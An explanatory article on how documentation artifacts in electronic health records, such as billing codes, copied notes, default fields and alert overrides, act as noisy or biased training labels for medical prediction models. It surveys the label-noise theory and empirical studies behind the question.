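# Clinical documentation artifacts as misleading training labels for medical models

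## How an entry in a health record becomes a training label

A medical prediction model is a program that estimates something about a patient, such as whether she has diabetes or will catch an infection during a hospital stay. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They give a learning algorithm data from many past patients, with each patient's inputs (age, laboratory results, medicines) paired with an answer, called the label, which in the simplest case is yes or no. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make its outputs match the labels as closely as it can.

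Developers usually take labels from the health record, the electronic file of notes, codes, measurements, orders and logs that a hospital or practice keeps on each person, rather than examining patients themselves. These records exist mainly for patient care and hospital billing, as Bastarache points out in *Using Phecodes for Research with the Electronic Health Record* (2021), and those purposes still shape the entries when researchers reuse them. A documentation artifact is an entry whose content comes from the software, rules or incentives of record-keeping rather than from the patient's condition. If developers use one as a label, the model learns to predict the artifact along with the illness, or instead of it.

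### From the bedside to the dataset

Suppose a US hospital admits a 70-year-old woman with a fever and a cough. A doctor examines her and writes a note. The next morning, the doctor copies most of that note into a new one and changes a few lines. A nurse fills in an admission form on which some fields are required and others are pre-filled. When the doctor orders an antibiotic, a warning appears about a drug the patient already takes. The doctor judges the risk small, picks a reason from a menu and goes ahead, and the system logs the click. The patient goes home on the fourth day, and her discharge summary reads "probable pneumonia".

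A certified medical coder who has never met the patient then reads the record and assigns primary and secondary diagnosis codes, along with codes for any procedures. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* explains that an algorithm sorts these codes into a diagnosis-related group, and that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has based its payments for hospital stays on these codes and groups since 1983.

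The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a catalogue of diseases, symptoms, findings and injuries maintained by the World Health Organization. More than 100 countries use it to track illness and death, and some also use it to pay hospitals. American hospitals use an extended version, ICD-10-CM, which is so detailed that Bastarache counts 113 codes for type 1 diabetes.

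The people who assign codes vary by place. In Scandinavia, they are commonly junior doctors, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*. In the four Tasmanian emergency departments covered in *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, clinicians assign the codes, and coding understandably comes second to care. Software also has a growing role in coding. In *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, Emerson (2026) reported on AI-assisted coding in hospitals. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reported on the dispute over whether such tools raise costs.

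Coders in the United States must follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which two federal agencies publish, the National Center for Health Statistics and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. Under these guidelines, a clinician's statement that the patient has a condition is enough for a code, and the coder does not test that statement against clinical criteria. For a hospital stay, coders leave out an abnormal laboratory result unless the clinician has indicated that it is significant, although they may ask the clinician about it. A low hemoglobin value that nobody comments on can therefore sit in the record without a code for anemia.

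The rules for coding an uncertain diagnosis also depend on the setting. If a hospital discharge document gives a diagnosis as "probable" or "suspected", CMS and NCHS instruct coders to code it as if it were established. For an outpatient visit, coders must record the symptoms instead. Under these rules, the woman in the example leaves the hospital with a code for pneumonia. If the same doctor had seen her in a clinic and written the same two words, the correct codes would have been for fever and cough. Bastarache writes more generally that a code can comply with the guidelines and still be wrong about the patient, because a diagnosis expresses a probability and may change as the evidence comes in.

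Researchers build a training dataset after the entries are recorded, sometimes years later. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, drawing on their work predicting bloodstream infections at a Belgian university hospital. Staff and devices first collect the data. A data extraction engineer then copies entries from the hospital's databases into simpler tables, which a researcher turns into a dataset for training an algorithm. Each stage can make the data reflect the patient's state less accurately. Coders usually assign diagnosis codes after discharge, without recording when the diagnosis was made. American hospitals flag whether a condition was present on admission, but the flag gives no day or hour. Albu and colleagues consider diagnosis codes generally unsuitable for predicting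 acute events during a stay.

Researchers must still decide which codes count as a "yes". The obvious rule is to count a patient as a case if any code from a chosen list appears. Because stray codes are common, many researchers require codes on two separate dates, a convention known as the rule of two. It goes back to a study of 6,005 patients, described by Bastarache, in which researchers compared code counts for four conditions with a manual review of the records. They scored each rule on a measure that combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of patients it flags who are true cases. Requiring two or more codes gave the best average score but was the best choice for only one of the four conditions. The rule suits chronic illness better than acute illness, so the woman with pneumonia, whose illness began and ended within one stay, could well enter the dataset as a "no".

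Some projects have doctors read the records and write down the right answer. Albu and colleagues warn that such review is laborious and prone to error; a panel of experts reduces the error but adds labor. Checking the model a year after its introduction also requires the same experts to repeat the same procedure, which is rarely feasible. By contrast, recorded entries cost almost nothing, and hospitals have millions of them. In medical imaging, a precise diagnosis takes up the time of specialized radiologists, so developers of large datasets often use a program to extract labels from the text of health records, as *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives the same reason for imperfect labels in very large datasets generally: finding the true answer for every example may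 be impractical and expensive.

### The intended target and its substitute

The target condition is what a model's makers want it to predict, in this case pneumonia. A proxy label is the recorded entry they use in its place, here the pneumonia code. Specification error is the gap between the target they train the model on and the target they intend. It can exist even if every entry is correct under the rules used to make it, as the two codings of "probable pneumonia" show.

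*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a blood value in the range of a disease, a clinician's awareness of the condition, and a diagnosis in the record. A person may have the abnormal value for years before a clinician notices it, and the clinician may then reasonably decide that a borderline result needs no diagnosis. A model trained on recorded diagnoses may therefore learn who is likely to receive a diagnosis rather than who has the disease. For this reason, *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) advises developers to choose a reliable proxy and allow for the error in it.

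Four kinds of entry cause most of the problems discussed here, and all four appear in the hospital stay above. Developers use billing codes as disease labels, but a code reflects what a clinician documented and how payment rules applied to it. Copy-forward, the reuse of text from an earlier note, can leave Monday's finding in Thursday's note, and a program reading that note will treat it as Thursday's finding. Required fields and default entries produce values that look like observations. A "normal" may mean that a nurse examined the patient, or only that nobody changed the default. An alert override is a clinician's decision to go ahead with an order despite a software warning. Overrides are unreliable labels for useless warnings because a doctor may override an accurate one when the patient needs the drug anyway.

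### Measuring the error in a label

Researchers assess the accuracy of a proxy label by comparing it with a reference standard, which is better evidence about the same patients, such as a laboratory assay or expert chart review. Four proportions summarize the comparison. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the label marks as having it, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unmarked. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of marked people who have the condition, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unmarked people who do not.

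In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have a disease, and the code for it has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code present | 600 | 180 | 780 |
| Code absent | 400 | 8,820 | 9,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 600 out of 780, or 77%, and the NPV is 8,820 out of 9,220, or 95.7%. Although 9,420 of the 10,000 labels are right, 400 of the 1,000 sick people are labeled healthy. A sensitivity of 60% is only one plausible value. For heart attacks, *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* cites validation studies in which the sensitivity of the codes ranged from 36% to 94%.

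PPV also depends on how common the disease is, so a figure from one hospital may not hold at another. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients were sick, the same code, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would correctly mark 60 of them and wrongly mark 198 of the 9,900 healthy patients. Its PPV would fall from 77% to 23%.

### Errors in inputs and errors in labels

A model can use an entry as an input or as a label, and the same mistake has different consequences in each role. If the record omits that some patients smoke, and smoking is an input to a model of lung disease, the model will predict less well than it might have. But if the labels are sound, a test on new patients will reveal the weakness, and the developers can look for a better source of smoking data. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), a survey centered on images, describes errors in inputs as usually less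 harmful than errors in labels.

Label errors also distort the test results, because developers normally test a model on patients held back from training, whose labels come from the same record by the same rule. In the table, a perfect model would flag exactly the 1,000 people who have the disease. Scored against the code, 600 of those flags would count as correct and 400 as false alarms, and the 180 healthy people with a code would count as missed cases. The model's apparent PPV would be 60% and its apparent sensitivity 77%. A model that reproduced the code exactly would score 100% on both measures and appear better than the perfect model, even though it would miss 400 sick people.

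The example is extreme because no real model reproduces its labels exactly. But a model's apparent performance against noisy labels can substantially overstate its accuracy on clean data, a well-known risk that *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes. It is less clear how often this changes which model looks best. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across ten datasets, and warned that such errors could lead practitioners to choose the wrong model. Yet the ranking of models on those benchmarks stayed the same after the researchers removed or corrected the errors. That result is somewhat reassuring where errors are few and scattered, but less so where 40% of sick patients lack a code and a model can learn the reasons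 for the omissions.

### One error rate or many

The table cannot show whether there are such reasons. Under constant-rate noise, label error affects all patients with the condition at one rate and all patients without it at another. Theorists call this class-conditional noise, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the usual requirement that the two rates add up to less than 1. The rates in the table, 0.40 and 0.02, meet this requirement because they add up to 0.42. If they added up to exactly 1, the code would be equally common in patients with and without the condition, so it would carry no information about who has it.

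Under patient-dependent noise, the error rate varies with the patient, clinician, site or payer. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 sick people see a doctor often, and 90% of them have the code. The other 500 seldom see one, and 30% of them have the code. The total is still 600 (450 plus 150), and every cell of the table is the same as before. But frequent visitors now make up three quarters of the correctly coded patients, though they are only half of the sick. If the inputs include the number of visits, an algorithm can find that pattern and treat frequent visits as a sign of the disease.

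The field is divided over whether a condition goes uncoded at the same rate in all patients who have it, or far more often in some than in others. Some researchers regard such errors as noise that large datasets and robust training can absorb. Their case is strongest if the rate is constant, because the sick patients with a code then resemble the sick patients without one. Others think the labels describe how clinicians document care and how insurers pay for it. They expect the rate to vary, in which case more data would make the model learn the wrong target more precisely. The question is empirical, and the answer may differ from one kind of entry to the next.

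## The case that imperfect labels are good enough

Researchers who train on recorded labels know that many of the labels are wrong. They argue that expert labels are too scarce to train on, that hospitals have millions of recorded labels, and that random errors cancel out over enough patients. The scarcity of expert labels is hard to dispute. Suppose a safety team wants to find severe allergic reactions after a vaccination. *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings* (Hong, Nelson and Williamson, 2026) uses 5% as a typical frequency for some vaccine reactions. At that rate, a doctor who reads 200 randomly chosen charts will find about ten cases, which is very few to train a model on.

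The usual approach is to train a model on imperfect labels and test it on confirmed ones. Researchers call a diagnosis confirmed by chart review a gold-standard label. A silver-standard label is a proxy that a program derives from recorded entries, such as the number of times a diagnosis code appears or a laboratory value above some threshold. Training on silver labels is called weak supervision. In *Identifying anaphylaxis using weakly-supervised prediction models and natural language processing*, the model learns from counts of codes and of mentions in the notes, and the few chart-reviewed cases are used only to test it. *A Weakly Supervised Transformer for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Subphenotyping from EHRs* (2025) describes a method that trains on both kinds of label. The gold labels stay fixed, while the model's own predictions replace the silver ones after each round.

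### How random errors cancel out

The mathematical case is short. Let *a* be the probability that the record marks a healthy patient as having the disease, and *b* the probability that it misses a sick one. Let *x* stand for everything the model knows about a patient. A marked patient is either sick and correctly marked, or healthy and wrongly marked, so

P(marked | x) = (1 − b) · P(sick | x) + a · (1 − P(sick | x)).

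Collecting the terms gives

P(marked | x) = a + (1 − a − b) · P(sick | x).

A model trained on the record estimates the left-hand side. The right-hand side is linear in the true risk and increases with it whenever *a* + *b* is below 1. Patients at higher risk of the disease are then more likely to have a code, so the model ranks them in the right order even though some of its training labels were wrong.

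For the code in the earlier table, *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.40, so a patient's chance of receiving the code is 0.02 plus 0.58 times their true risk. Patients with true risks of 10%, 50% and 90% have a 7.8%, 31% and 54.2% chance of receiving it. These chances are poor estimates of risk, but a clinic that can only follow up its 500 highest-risk patients would pick the same 500 using either the true risks or these chances. Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can also recover the true risk by subtracting 0.02 and dividing by 0.58.

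Random label errors can shrink the recorded differences in risk between patients, so it takes more patients to detect them. For example, if two groups have true risks of 10% and 20%, the recorded rates might be 7.8% and 13.6%, which reduces the gap from 10 points to 5.8. With 100 patients in each group, chance alone typically moves the observed gap by about four points, and a model could easily miss the difference. With 10,000 in each, chance typically moves it by less than half a point. The random errors average out in the sense that the order of patients by risk becomes clear, although the probabilities remain biased.

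Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved a general version of this result, showing that a developer can optimize the AUROC and the balanced error without knowing the labels' error rates. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and the balanced error averages the error rates among the sick and the healthy. They also gave strong evidence that essentially no other measures have this property. To optimize ordinary accuracy, the developer has to move the cutoff. A model normally flags anyone whose estimated probability exceeds 50%, but with the code in the table the right cutoff is 31%. A developer who left it at 50% would flag only patients whose true risk was above 83%.

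### Why a good model can look worse than it is

Constant-rate errors also affect the test. Suppose developers test a model with a true AUROC of 0.85 against the code in the table. The AUROC they measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen marked patient higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The marked patient is sick with probability 0.769 (the PPV), and the unmarked patient is healthy with probability 0.957 (the NPV). Since either patient can be sick or healthy, there are four possible pairs.

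| Marked patient | Unmarked patient | Share of pairs | Chance that the marked patient scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | Healthy | 73.6% | 0.85 |
| Healthy | Healthy | 22.1% | 0.50 |
| Sick | Sick | 3.3% | 0.50 |
| Healthy | Sick | 1.0% | 0.15 |

The two middle rows are coin tosses because, at a constant rate, the sick patients with a code are a random sample of all the sick, and the healthy patients with a code are a random sample of all the healthy. Weighting each chance by its share gives 0.754. In general,

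measured AUROC = 0.5 + (PPV + NPV − 1) · (true AUROC − 0.5),

which is Menon and colleagues' result in the terms used here. The factor in the table is about 0.73, so a true 0.85 reads as about 0.75. Even a perfect model would read as 0.86.

People who train on recorded labels can therefore say that their published AUROCs are, if anything, too low, but this follows only if the label errors have no pattern that a model could learn. The 2015 proof also bounds how far a model's AUROC can fall short of the best possible, and training on labels with errors multiplies that bound by 1 divided by the same factor, or 1.38 here. The bound grows without limit as a code becomes less informative.

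### Learning with no expert labels at all

PheNorm, one of the methods Hong and colleagues tested, needs no gold labels for training. It takes the logarithm of each patient's count of relevant codes or mentions and adjusts it for how much care the patient has had, often measured by the number of notes. It then randomly replaces some of these values with the average and fits a regression that predicts the original values from the remaining data, so the score has to use the rest of the record. Finally, it assumes that the scores form two overlapping bell curves, one for people with the disease and one for people without it, and calculates the probability that each patient has the disease.

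The researchers simulated 2,500 datasets for each of several scenarios. The algorithms trained on 9,800 patients whose true status was hidden and were scored on 200 whose status was known. In the simplest simulation, with informative silver labels, PheNorm's AUROC was 1.00 when 40% of patients had the disease and almost as high when 5% did. When the silver labels barely differed between sick and healthy patients, every method performed at roughly chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.56. A more complex method, sureLDA, often did well in other scenarios, but it did poorly in the simplest simulation when the disease was rare, even with informative labels. Only about 15% of the patients it flagged there were true cases.

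The formula implies that a large dataset cannot make up for an uninformative label. The near-perfect scores also come from a favorable setup. In the simplest simulation, each patient had exactly one clinical note, which removed any differences in how much care people received.

PheNorm was built for counts, but many useful signals are yes or no, such as whether a patient received a certain drug. Wang, Slaughter and Nelson (2026) adapted the method to such signals in *Using binary silver labels in electronic health records-based computable phenotyping algorithms* and reported strong discrimination, again in simulations.

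### Tests on errors that occurred naturally

The best recent evidence that imperfect labels are good enough comes from the Coombe, a maternity hospital in Dublin. Midwives there record gestational diabetes, which begins during pregnancy, by choosing from a drop-down list. The hospital's diabetes team keeps a separate database of women whose diagnosis the laboratory has confirmed. In *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning*, Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources across 37,651 records. The drop-down entries missed 564 of the 3,952 women in the team's database and marked 771 women who were not in it.

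They then trained two logistic regression models to predict the condition from information collected at about the 12th week, one using the drop-down entries, errors included, and the other using only records on which the two sources agreed. Both models had an AUROC of 0.817 on held-out records where the sources agreed, so cleaning the training labels did not improve performance. Three other algorithms gave similar results, with differences of at most 0.004.

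The theory explains only part of this. When Germaine and colleagues tested the cleanly trained model against the drop-down entries, its AUROC was 0.814. In the years they modeled, the entry had a PPV of 84% and an NPV of about 98%, so constant-rate errors should have lowered the AUROC to about 0.76. The model must have scored the wrongly marked women much like women with the condition. Midwives may have made most of their mistakes with high-risk women, or some of the women counted as errors may have had diabetes that the team's database missed. Either way, the errors were not constant-rate, and the model trained on the entries still performed well. But the test set excluded every woman whose status was in dispute, so the results don't show whether either model would have found the 564 cases the record missed.

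The team also added random errors to the labels. Errors in the training labels lowered performance gradually, while false positives in the test labels lowered measured performance sharply. About 12% of the women had the condition, so wrongly marking one healthy woman in ten as having it cuts the labels' PPV from 100% to about 57%. Under the shrinkage formula, an AUROC of 0.817 would then be measured as 0.68. Missing one sick woman in ten barely changes the measured AUROC.

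Two earlier studies of natural errors were less favorable to using recorded labels as they stand. In *Leveraging Information Redundancy of Real-World Data Through Distant Supervision*, Cohen, Lanson and colleagues (2024) tried to find biopsy dates in the notes of cancer patients at the Paris public hospitals. For patients biopsied there, the date also appears in a pathology report. A program matched dates across the two sources to label up to 16,200 examples without an expert reading them. In a sample that an oncologist checked, 91% of the dates labeled as biopsies were correct, but the program found only 62% of the biopsy dates.

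The test labels were an oncologist's readings of 1,474 dates in 101 documents. Each model's score is its F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV. On the dataset that gave the best result, ordinary training on automatic labels scored 0.44. A method that changes a label when the model has little confidence in it raised the score to 0.70, close to but still below the 0.76 reached by a model trained on expert labels from no more than 60 documents.

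The automatic labels came only from patients biopsied in the hospital, and the model trained on them found 90% of biopsy dates for those patients but 69% for patients biopsied elsewhere. Most of this gap probably doesn't come from the labels, because the expert-trained model had almost the same one, 93% against 75%. Cohen and colleagues suspect that doctors describe outside biopsies differently.

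Boughorbel, Jarray and colleagues (2018), in *Alternating Loss Correction for Preterm-Birth Prediction from EHR Data with Noisy Labels*, had two sets of labels for predicting preterm birth 90 days before delivery. The first came from diagnosis codes in the records of 23,172 mothers. The second came from newborns' records, which contain more information about prematurity. De-identification had removed the link between the newborns' and mothers' records, so the researchers matched 23,578 babies to mothers by admission and discharge times. When they checked the second set on 2,133 women who had both labels, it was right 72% of the time.

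Their correction uses the formula above, with error rates estimated from the 2,133 women. When the model trained on the matched labels, they adjusted its predicted probabilities using those rates before comparing them with the labels, so the comparison allowed for the expected errors. They alternated this with ordinary training on the mothers' codes.

| Training labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Matched labels only | 0.712 |
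| Both sets mixed, no correction | 0.779 |
| Mothers' codes only | 0.807 |
| Both sets, alternating with correction | 0.828 |

Doubling the data with uncorrected labels made the model worse, but with corrected labels the added data gave a small gain. Mismatched timestamps probably have little to do with a mother's medical history, so the error rate may be about as constant across patients as it gets in real records. Even so, about 23,000 patients were too few for the errors to average out. The "clean" test labels were themselves billing codes, so the study measures how well a model recovers one recorded label from another.

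### Tests on errors that researchers added

Most of the research on noise-robust training uses artificial errors. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, reviewed 60 papers published between 2016 and 2023. Forty-five of them analyzed images, and only a handful used health records. The techniques mostly came from general machine learning:

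- Some methods find suspicious labels, typically those the model fits badly, and remove, revise or downweight them.
- Loss correction, as in the preterm-birth study, builds the estimated error rates into training.
- Robust loss functions limit the penalty for confidently disagreeing with a label, so that a wrong label pulls less on the model.
- Label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 with less extreme values, and mix-up trains on weighted averages of two patients and their labels.

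Most of the studies in the review found substantial harm when developers ignored label errors, especially with small samples. In one, randomly flipping 2% of the labels significantly reduced accuracy on chest X-rays. Wei and colleagues nonetheless think the remedies are effective and easy enough to use to become standard in medical research.

The reviewers' main complaint is that medical researchers largely ignore label errors unless they are studying them. They also criticize how remedies are tested. Researchers either evaluate against verified labels or add errors to the training part of an existing dataset, usually by flipping labels at random, and treat the original labels as the truth. The reviewers consider errors that depend on the patient's features the most convincing simulation, but found that researchers rarely used them.

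Li, Luo and Aickelin (2025), in *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records*, tried both kinds. Their method sorts training examples by how well the model fits the recorded label. It keeps the labels that fit well, blends the doubtful ones with the model's predictions and doesn't use the worst. They flipped labels in two hospital datasets and 13 general benchmarks, and averaged the F1 scores over all 15.

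| Labels flipped | Ordinary network | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 0.793 | 0.831 |
| 40%, at random | 0.606 | 0.767 |
| 40%, depending on the example's features | 0.563 | 0.737 |
| 50%, at random | 0.482 | 0.681 |

The method recovers much of the performance lost to label errors, and feature-dependent errors reduce performance only somewhat more than random ones. But on the two hospital datasets alone, the improvement was about 2%. F1 was a weak test on one of them, because some rival methods scored 0.86 while giving every patient the same prediction.

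*Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) shows a sharper difference between the two kinds of error. With half the labels flipped at random, its medical image classifier kept an accuracy of 89.8% on one dataset, while the best rival reached 58.0%. The paper does not claim that the classifier outperforms its rivals when errors are concentrated in ambiguous images. Those errors partly follow the real boundary between the classes, so a model that ignores erratic labels can still learn them.

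Testing against the original labels has a further weakness, since those labels may also be wrong. In *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, a physician checked 200 labels that a set of rules had assigned to pairs of events in clinical notes and judged 40 incorrect. The reported model scores measure agreement with the same rules.

### If the rate is not constant

The derivation depends on *a* and *b* being the same for every patient. If they vary, the formula still holds for each patient, but the patients no longer share one line, so a patient with a lower risk of disease can have a higher chance of a code than one with a higher risk.

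*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that label errors can vary widely between patients without changing the most accurate yes-or-no rule. This holds if the error rate is always below 50% and is the same for sick and healthy patients with the same features. The result gives little reassurance about a billing code that misses 40% of sick patients and wrongly marks 2% of healthy ones.

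Their result for rankings is more useful. Imperfect labels preserve the order of patients by risk if both error rates are highest for borderline cases and fall as the diagnosis becomes clearer in either direction. The miss rate minus the false-mark rate must also not grow as risk rises. They tested the idea on handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels mostly where the digits were easy to confuse. With about 45% of the labels flipped, a suitable algorithm classified 81% of cleanly labeled test digits correctly, compared with 69% for a standard one.

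Developers can have experts check a sample of the labels, estimate the error rates and correct for them, as in the preterm-birth study. That study used one pair of error rates for all the women. If the rates differ between patient groups, developers need a checked sample from each group, and must know which groups to check.

The 2016 conditions are plausible when a person examines and labels each case, because people make most of their mistakes on hard cases. They are less plausible when an entry depends on whether anyone examined the patient at all. A patient with severe, unmistakable disease who never sees a doctor has no code for it. Without the conditions, Menon and colleagues can offer no general guarantee that the ranking holds.

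## The case that records measure care, not disease

A sick patient gets a recorded diagnosis only if they seek care, a clinician suspects the disease and tests for it, and someone writes down and codes the result, sometimes because an insurer pays for the code. Critics of recorded labels conclude that a model trained on them learns who gets tested, noticed and billed for, as well as who is sick. They accept that random errors average out over enough patients, but argue that these steps don't happen at random and that a model can learn what drives them.

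### Why the healthier patient can rank first

A patient's recording propensity is the probability that someone like her, if she has the disease, has it in her record. Call it *e*(x), where x again stands for everything the model knows about a patient. Suppose for now that healthy people never have the entry. A patient then has it only if she is sick and someone recorded the disease, so

P(recorded | x) = P(sick | x) · *e*(x).

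This is the earlier formula for constant-rate errors, except that the false-mark rate *a* is zero and *e*(x), which can differ between patients, replaces the fixed 1 − *b*. If *e*(x) is the same for everyone, the ranking is still correct. But suppose patient A seldom sees a doctor and patient B sees one every month.

| | Chance of disease | Recording propensity | Chance of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
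| Patient A | 30% | 0.3 | 9% |
| Patient B | 15% | 0.9 | 13.5% |

If patient A is twice as likely as patient B to be sick, but B's illness is three times as likely to be recorded when present, a model that perfectly estimates the chance of an entry will rank B above A. The ranking reverses like this whenever the ratio of B's recording rate to A's is larger than the ratio of A's risk to B's.

More data makes this worse. In a dataset with 100 patients like A and 100 like B, about 9 of the A patients and 13 or 14 of the B patients would have the entry. In nearly one in five such datasets, the A group would by chance have at least as many patients with the entry as the B group. With 10,000 patients of each kind, that would almost never happen. A test on new patients from the same record would make the mistake look correct, because patients like B do have more entries.

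Correcting for a single error rate doesn't help either. If A's and B's groups are the same size, half of all the sick patients have the entry. Dividing both scores by 0.5 gives 18% for A and 27% for B, so B still comes first.

A varying propensity can also be harmless if it rises with risk, because the product of the two then rises too and the ranking stays the same. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, consider this pattern natural in medicine, because diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. But they note that whether a sick person goes to a doctor depends on socioeconomic status as well as symptoms. There is no reason to expect a propensity that depends on income to rise with risk, and it may well fall.

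### Why recorded data cannot separate the two factors

Suppose a developer finds that 9% of patients like A have the entry. Perhaps 30% of them are sick and clinicians record 30% of cases, or 90% are sick and clinicians record 10% of cases, or 9% are sick and clinicians record every case. All three explanations predict the same records, so the developer can't tell which is right by collecting more records.

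In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) call the problem "ill-defined" because one can explain the data perfectly by setting the propensity to 1 for everyone and training a model to predict the entry. Ordinary training does this when it counts every patient without the entry as healthy.

Positive-unlabeled learning is the branch of machine learning that treats a missing entry as unknown instead of negative. Health records are one of its standard examples, since they list the diseases a clinician has diagnosed and rarely the ones a patient doesn't have. Its methods get around the problem by assuming something about how entries arise:

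- Most methods assume that the propensity is the same for all sick patients. To estimate it, they usually look for a group of patients who certainly have the disease and take the share of them with the entry.
- Bekker and Davis let the propensity vary, but only with features that the developer names in advance, such as the number of visits. Their method alternates between estimating who is sick and estimating the propensity. It works best if every combination of those features includes some patients who are certainly sick.
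- Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, assume that the risk and the propensity both follow logistic curves, with different parameters. They prove that the data then determine those parameters.
- If a hospital tests patients under a fixed protocol, the developer may already know the propensity and can divide by it.

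These assumptions are hard to defend for diagnosis codes. For example, patients on insulin nearly always have diabetes, but they also nearly always have a code for it, because the prescription followed the diagnosis. Estimating the propensity from these patients would make it look close to 1 for everyone. The logistic method depends on the true curves having the assumed shape. It also multiplies the two curves, so swapping them gives the same result, and the developer must still decide which one represents the disease. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that even the assumption that propensity varies with known features fails if recording depends on something missing from the data. The clinician's habits could be such a factor.

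Real records also contain false entries, such as the code for "probable pneumonia", and the rate of these is unknown too. Estimating these rates requires evidence from outside the record. Jeong and colleagues had blood results for people whether or not a clinician had wanted a test, and found that propensities do vary with patients' features.

### Evidence from testing and spending

Clinicians record more about sicker people. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia, those with life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

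In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well a test order predicts survival, apart from the test's result. They studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year, 2005 to 2006, and predicted who would be alive three years later. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, whether a patient had the test was associated with whether they survived for 233 of 272 kinds of laboratory test (86%). Having the test was linked to a higher risk of death for 211 of these tests and a lower risk for the other 22, which included routine checkup tests such as cholesterol.

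For patients who had the same test twice, the researchers compared how well the results and the timing (the hour, the weekday and the gap between the two tests) predicted survival. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests where either was useful (68%). For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. had a lower three-year survival rate (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 p.m. whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour is a bad sign whatever its result.

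The models were deliberately crude, each using one kind of test and no diagnoses or medicines, so the 68% would probably not carry over to a full prediction model. The study also concerns inputs rather than labels, since its label was survival, which doesn't depend on anyone ordering a test. But it shows that ordinary entries contain detailed traces of clinicians' decisions, which a model needs to learn a recording propensity.

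*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a label that depends on care. US health systems were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a program that gives people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. The researchers obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

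The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, perhaps because they faced more barriers to care or trusted it less. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated Black patients' needs. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatic enrollments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

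The researchers also trained new models with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. When the manufacturer tried a label that combined health and cost, its measure of bias fell by 84%. Because the patients, inputs and training method stayed the same, the improvement came from changing the label, which is strong evidence for a specification error.

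The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it comes from diagnosis codes. If clinicians underdiagnose Black patients, the true gap is wider than the study found. Blood pressure and laboratory values showed a gap in the same direction, but a hospital has those values only for patients who had them measured.

### Unequal testing

Many developers take labels from test results and count untested patients as healthy. Definitions of sepsis, for instance, often rely on laboratory tests, so patients who weren't tested are automatically labeled negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examined what happens when clinicians test some groups less than others.

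A study of MIMIC-IV, a widely used dataset from a Boston hospital, compared testing rates across 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Clinicians ordered seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, significantly less often for Black patients. The gap doesn't prove that Black patients got too few tests, because the two groups may have differed in how many they needed. Showing undertesting would require comparing patients at the same risk.

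The researchers also simulated two groups of patients whose true status they knew. In the simulation, clinicians tested patients whose risk exceeded a threshold, plus a few others at random, and the threshold could be higher for one group. The researchers trained each model on the resulting labels and scored it against the patients' true status. When clinicians undertested the lower-risk group, the AUROCs for the two groups differed by at most 0.01, even if clinicians missed nearly all of that group's cases. When they undertested the higher-risk group, whose patients had high risk and low propensity like patient A, the gap widened as clinicians missed more cases.

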